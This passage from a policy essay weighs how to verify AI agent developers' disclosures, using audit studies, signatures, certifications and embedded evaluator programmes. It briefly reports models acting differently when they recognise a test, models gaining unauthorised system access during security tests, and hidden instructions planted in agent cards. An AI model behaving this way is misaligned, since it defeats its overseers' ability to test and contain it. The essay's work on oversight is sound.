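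The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a factory could undo the effect of higher pay by bribing the auditor, and repeat readings would do less if lenient auditors still won more customers. The regulator could close a factory, whereas a company that distrusts an agent can usually only decline to buy it. The change in the reports is therefore a better guide to what would happen with agents than the change in pollution.

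### Automatic monitors and app labels

Another way to stop people from misreporting is to remove their control over the reporting. Chinese cities used to have considerable control over their own air pollution data, and local officials had reason to make the air look clean. The central government then automated the monitors, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu, 2022) compared the figures just before and just after each switch. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have worsened so suddenly in so many cities on the day their monitors changed.

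If an agent's software copied every payment record straight to storage that the customer controls, the developer couldn't alter those copies after a mistake. But if the agent paid a supplier $900 instead of $90, the log would show only the $900 payment. Someone would still have to compare it with the invoice to find the error.

App store privacy labels are a closer parallel, since they are standard self-reports about software. Apple has required them since December 2020. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues recorded what 1,687 iPhone apps transmitted when they opened them without using them further. At least 276, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, because many apps collect more once somebody uses them. Factories' reports to the Toxics Release Inventory had similar problems when researchers compared them with readings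 from air monitors.

The app study was fairly cheap because the researchers needed only phones and the public versions of the apps. Some claims about an agent are as easy to check, but others require records that only the developer or its customers have.

### Five checks on one disclosure

A vendor that calls its disclosure "verified" could mean at least five things. The costs below are rough estimates for an invoice agent.

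| Check | What the checker needs | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The document is authentic | The developer's public key | Under a second of computer time |
| The document is complete | The list of required fields and the developer's full test records | Minutes to find a blank row, days to find an omitted test |
| It matches the version on sale | An ordinary customer account, and records of versions and settings | A few hours after each update |
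| Others can reproduce the test results | Test invoices, scoring rules, and a copy of the agent connected to fake accounts | Days or weeks |
| The claims hold in use | Customers' logs, bank records and complaints | Continuous work, and months before rare failures appear |

A developer that runs five full tests and reports only the best is much harder to catch than one that leaves the row on errors blank. A checker could detect the unreported tests if developers had to register each test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The register could stay confidential until an audit.

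The checker should obtain the agent as a customer would, to confirm that the disclosure matches the version on sale. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories a chance to run their pollution controls on those days. A developer that knows when its agent will be checked could similarly supply a more cautious version. The checker also has to compare documents with actual settings. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy allows it only to read data but whose login also lets it write data.

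A repeat test can be much smaller than the original and still expose a large exaggeration. Suppose a developer reports errors on 0.2% of invoices, and a checker runs 500 new ones. If the reported rate is accurate, the checker would expect about one error, and could investigate if there were four or more. An honest developer would face an investigation about 2% of the time. A developer whose true error rate was 1%, five times the reported figure, would face one about 74% of the time. This method would seldom detect a true rate of 0.3%, but that exaggeration would do less harm.

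The last check is the most informative for a buyer and the hardest to do. Customers' records cover unusual invoices, tired reviewers and frauds that no tester thought of. Tests can't replace these records, partly because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that this may be more common than the company believes. But customers may not want to share payment records, and some will never notice wrong payments.

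### What a signature proves

Checking a signature takes the least effort of any check, and it is also the easiest to mistake for the others. When a developer signs an A2A agent card, its software computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses a secret key to turn that fingerprint into a signature. The buyer's software then uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches the file. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails.

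But the software does not compare the card's claims with the agent's performance, so a signed card passes even if its accuracy figure of 99.8% is invented.

Signatures still have two uses. A criminal who takes over a developer's website can replace the agent card there but can't sign the new one without the developer's secret key. A2A makes signatures optional, so this protects only buyers whose software requires one. A signature also makes it hard for a developer to deny later that it made a claim, which matters if the claim turns out to be false.

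Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built software that also examines the wording of a card. It looks for signs of manipulation, such as hidden instructions or a weather assistant that offers cryptocurrency transactions. With the best language model, it caught 97.0% of the attacks the researchers planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On invented cards, it caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of attacks, depending on the model. Such software could screen out crude frauds, but it can't detect an error rate that is false but plausible, because the wording doesn't show that the number is wrong.

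### What certificates leave out

A SOC 2 report takes much more work than a signature, but it examines the company's controls rather than its agent. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to include four other categories, such as privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

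ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it concerns AI. But as Hsu and colleagues point out, it certifies that an organization has a well-structured system for managing AI and does not cover how any particular agent behaves. In both schemes, the company also picks and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Professional rules and the risk of losing a licence restrain auditors, but Gujarat also had such rules.

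Some groups are now trying to certify agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025, with outside auditors to assess agents against it. The link to insurance could make a certificate more credible, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent causes losses. But a certifier also gains customers by approving agents, so a buyer would want to know who bears those losses and how many applicants fail.

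Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance for agents in financial firms. At Level 1, the firm compiles a profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent, and at Level 3 a qualified outsider runs the tests. Each profile covers the agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, its permitted actions and its controls. The overall level is the lowest level among these four parts, so a firm can't call an agent independently verified if an outsider checked only its controls.

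They also propose a separate benchmark with hidden tasks that change over time, which would let buyers compare agents from different firms. The benchmark would be the most expensive option, and they say it needs more research. The whole scheme is still a working draft, so there is no certificate yet for buyers to ask for.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The most thorough outside checks of AI developers concern catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. They are of little direct use to a deployer choosing an agent to process invoices, but they are the best available evidence of what access costs and who controls the results.

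METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done much of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on much less access. It assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also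 seen examples, missing from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An outsider who reads only the public version of a document can therefore form a more favourable view than one who reads all of it. The review also shows that an evaluator can criticize a company that has the power to silence it, but we can't tell from one published criticism how often other evaluators hold back.

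Anthropic has since changed its terms. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require some redactions.

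METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

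The same access led to a public disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Access at this level takes a lot of time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. That is more than 27 weeks of one person's work on a single company, and at the same rate, examining all 30 agents in the AI Agent Index would take about 16 years. An invoice agent should need far less time, but nobody could check every product this way.

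*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a narrower arrangement with METR and the AI research organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The assessors work within agreed limits and publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

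Two of the projects show how specific the limits are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

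Apollo soon used that right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might prevent the team from reaching a definite finding. A buyer who knew only that Apollo had assessed OpenAI's models could easily have assumed that the assessment found no problems.

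### Matching the check to the stakes

Close inspection is expensive, so rules should reserve it for the agents that could do the most damage. Three tiers of inspection would probably be enough.

| Stakes | Example | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Low: drafts and other actions that are easy to undo | An agent that prepares invoices for a person to approve | Self-report signed by a named manager |
| Medium: limited actions that are hard to undo | An agent that pays existing suppliers up to $1,000 | Signed self-report, with random spot checks |
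| High: large losses, or many customers exposed at once | An agent that can add suppliers and pay them any amount | Independent testing before sale and after major changes, with outside investigation of serious incidents |

The limits for one customer can understate the total risk. The specimen agent can pay out up to $10,000 a day for each customer without approval. Because 60 companies use it, a fraudster who found one reliable trick could take up to $600,000 in a day. With 5,000 customers, the figure would be $50 million. Regulators should therefore set the tier by the total that a single shared fault could cost across all customers, which means a developer could move up a tier just by selling more copies.

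Spot checks would replace the self-testing at Level 2 of Hsu and colleagues' scheme. A bank that tests an agent for its own use wants to know the truth, while a developer that tests an agent it is selling has a reason to flatter the result. Random checks can restrain the developer even if most disclosures never face one. Lying doesn't pay if

*s × d × F > G*

where *s* is the chance of a check, *d* is the chance that a check exposes the lie, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying. Suppose the regulator checks 20% of disclosures a year, as the researchers did with readings in Gujarat, and uses the 500-invoice test, which catches a fivefold exaggeration 74% of the time. If the lie would earn the developer $100,000, the penalty has to exceed about $680,000. A $50,000 fine would be just another business expense.

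For the highest tier, testing before sale isn't enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A company's payment approvals are one such control, so investigators need to learn from failures after a sale.

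An investigator should be chosen before an incident occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported the incidents on July 30 and was still planning an independent review with METR a month later. A customer that has lost money needs the developer to preserve the logs from the first day. The models reached the internet through a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment, so anyone who tests a payment agent should make sure that the money is fake.

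### Small developers and trade secrets

An independent test is a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $30,000 test would cost a developer with $1 million in revenue 3% of that, and one with $100 million 0.03%. The smaller developer might give up its product or, worse, try to stay in a lower tier by claiming restrictions it doesn't enforce.

A central pool would help with this as well as with auditors' incentives. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their sales, and the money could fund whichever tests the regulator or a standards body ordered. Large developers would object, with some justification, that they were subsidizing competitors, but they would also gain if customers learned to trust agents in general.

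Shared platforms could reduce the cost further. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an outsider verify a platform's ceiling once, so that developers can rely on the result for every agent they build on it. A two-person team would then pay only to test how well its own agent does its work.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some test material secret. A list of the hostile instructions that fooled an agent would help fraudsters, and test invoices may contain customers' bank details. The checker can work on the developer's premises so that the data never leave. Developers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a confidential test file when they run the test. An inspector who later sees the file can confirm that nobody has swapped it for an easier one.

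Buyers can accept some redactions if they know what difference the redactions make. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a good model for this. Every verification report should disclose who could edit it, whether they did, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. No one should be able to redact the headline results. A developer may have good reason to hide the exact wording of an attack, but it should still report how many attacks worked, such as 15 of 500.

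### Captured auditors and false statements

Social and operational ties can compromise an auditor, as money can. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it received free use of the company's models. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

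METR's published criticisms make it hard to argue that it is fully captured, but the argument about authority is strong, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful. Gujarat addressed this problem by giving factories no say in who audited them. For agents, a regulator could keep a list of qualified testers, assign them at random and have a second tester repeat some of their work. This would be harder for the most powerful models, which only a handful of organizations can test, than for invoice agents, which far more firms could learn to test.

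Independent testers also need to be qualified, since those who don't understand agents may miss the important failures. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said of Anthropic's programme that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, October 2026).

Penalties for false statements are the last safeguard, but they can backfire. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk already makes vendors less willing to share information. If a developer could be sued whenever its agent did worse than the published figure, its lawyers would replace specific figures like "0.2%" with vague claims like "industry-leading accuracy", or advise it not to test.

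The law should punish dishonesty and omission, and protect developers that publish unfavorable results. If a developer reports an error rate of 0.2% from a fair test and a later check finds 0.3%, it should have to correct the figure and tell its customers, but not pay a fine. A developer that ran five tests and hid the four worst results should pay a penalty large enough to make hiding them unprofitable. Developers in the highest tier should also not be allowed to write "not tested" for errors and attacks, because otherwise their safest legal strategy would be to avoid testing the agents they sell.
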